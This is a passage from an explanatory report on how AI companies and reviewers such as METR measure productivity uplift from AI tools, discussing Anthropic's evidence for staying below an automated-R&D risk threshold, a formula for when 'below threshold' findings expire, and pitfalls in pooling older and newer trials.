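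The evidence for staying below the threshold has come mainly from benchmarks, surveys and comparisons with earlier models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, Anthropic listed a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, two suites of AI research tasks and an internal survey. In a comment quoted in *wunan's shortform*, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk said that the research tests were all close to saturation, and that the heavy users surveyed reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3. He suspected that these self-reports were inflated, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon. Under the formula above, a 2-fold gain for all researchers would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a 3-fold gain about 1.8 times. How close Anthropic was to the threshold therefore depends heavily on how much its staff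 exaggerated their gains.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists further evidence that Anthropic shared with METR but did not publish. The evidence includes an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, details of follow-up conversations with survey participants, and the survey questions, without which the reported multiples are hard to interpret.

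For later models, Anthropic relied partly on rankings. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Such a ranking is easy to produce, and it is sound evidence if Mythos 5 is safely below the threshold and the evaluations cover the abilities that matter. It doesn't require converting scores to hours saved, but the conclusion then depends on the judgement about Mythos 5. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, it found research capabilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, so a ranking could no longer show that the new model was clearly less capable. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff.

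None of this evidence comes from a field trial. A trial with research staff could replace the self-reported uplift with a measured one, but the company would still have to convert the measured uplift into a rate of progress.

If tools keep improving, a finding that uplift is below the mark goes stale, while a finding that it is above the mark does not. A company could therefore give each "below" finding an expiry date, based on how long the upper end of the interval would take to reach the mark:

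$$T = \frac{\ln(\text{mark}) - \ln(\text{upper end of interval})}{\text{drift per month}}.$$

Suppose a trial finds that AI makes researchers twice as productive, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.7, and the mark is 3.5. If the drift is as fast as in METR's trials, the finding expires after about five months. Drift inside an AI company could easily be faster, since its staff get new models before anyone else.

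Holding the model fixed doesn't remove this problem. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform with the same model after a few years of practice. A release decision depends on performance after those years of practice, but a trial run before the release can measure only current performance.

Outsiders often can't judge such findings. Another expert said that readers of a model's published report may not be able to tell whether participants had a day or a week for a task. STREAM would require companies to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, any notable disagreements about the results, and how long they allowed for interpreting them before release. Paskov and colleagues say that policy decisions should rest on several studies with different designs, because no single trial can settle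 whether a system is safe.

### Reviews that combine old and new trials

Imas (2026) updates his review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, as new research appears. He writes the summaries with the help of language models and checks them by hand, which makes frequent updates practical. He will have more studies to add, since CGD finds that AI trials are on track to make up one in five newly registered trials in economics and development, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier.

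An updated review often still contains old results. Imas warns that his dates may be publication dates rather than study dates. One paper he lists under 2024 is about the 2021 rollout of GitHub Copilot. Another, from February 2026, tested an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a model older than GPT-5. His entry on METR's first trial doesn't name the models. The version of his review that covers research to March 2026 does not include METR's repeat of that trial, perhaps because METR distrusted the results.

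Sorting studies by date can suggest a false trend. On Imas's list, the 2023 Copilot trial showed a speed-up and METR's 2025 trial showed a slowdown. A reader could conclude that AI tools had become worse, but the two trials used very different tasks.

Pooling results into one average can hide a real trend. Weighting METR's estimates of +19%, −18% and −4% by their precision, a standard method, gives an average of +2%, with a 95% interval from −7% to +12%. The data may show a slowdown with early-2025 tools and a time saving with later ones, but the average looks like a fairly precise finding that AI makes no difference. Adding more old trials would narrow the interval without making the average more relevant.

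The safer approach is to pool only trials of the same generation of tools and show the newest group separately. If there are too few trials for that, an analyst can give older ones less weight by adding expected drift to their error, as in the formula for an ageing result. For METR's original and returning developers, ordinary pooling gives +9%. Treating the first result as seven months out of date, with a drift of 0.053 a month, gives −14%, because the newer estimate then has about seven times the weight of the older one. This drift rate comes from the same two trials, so a real analysis would need one from another source.
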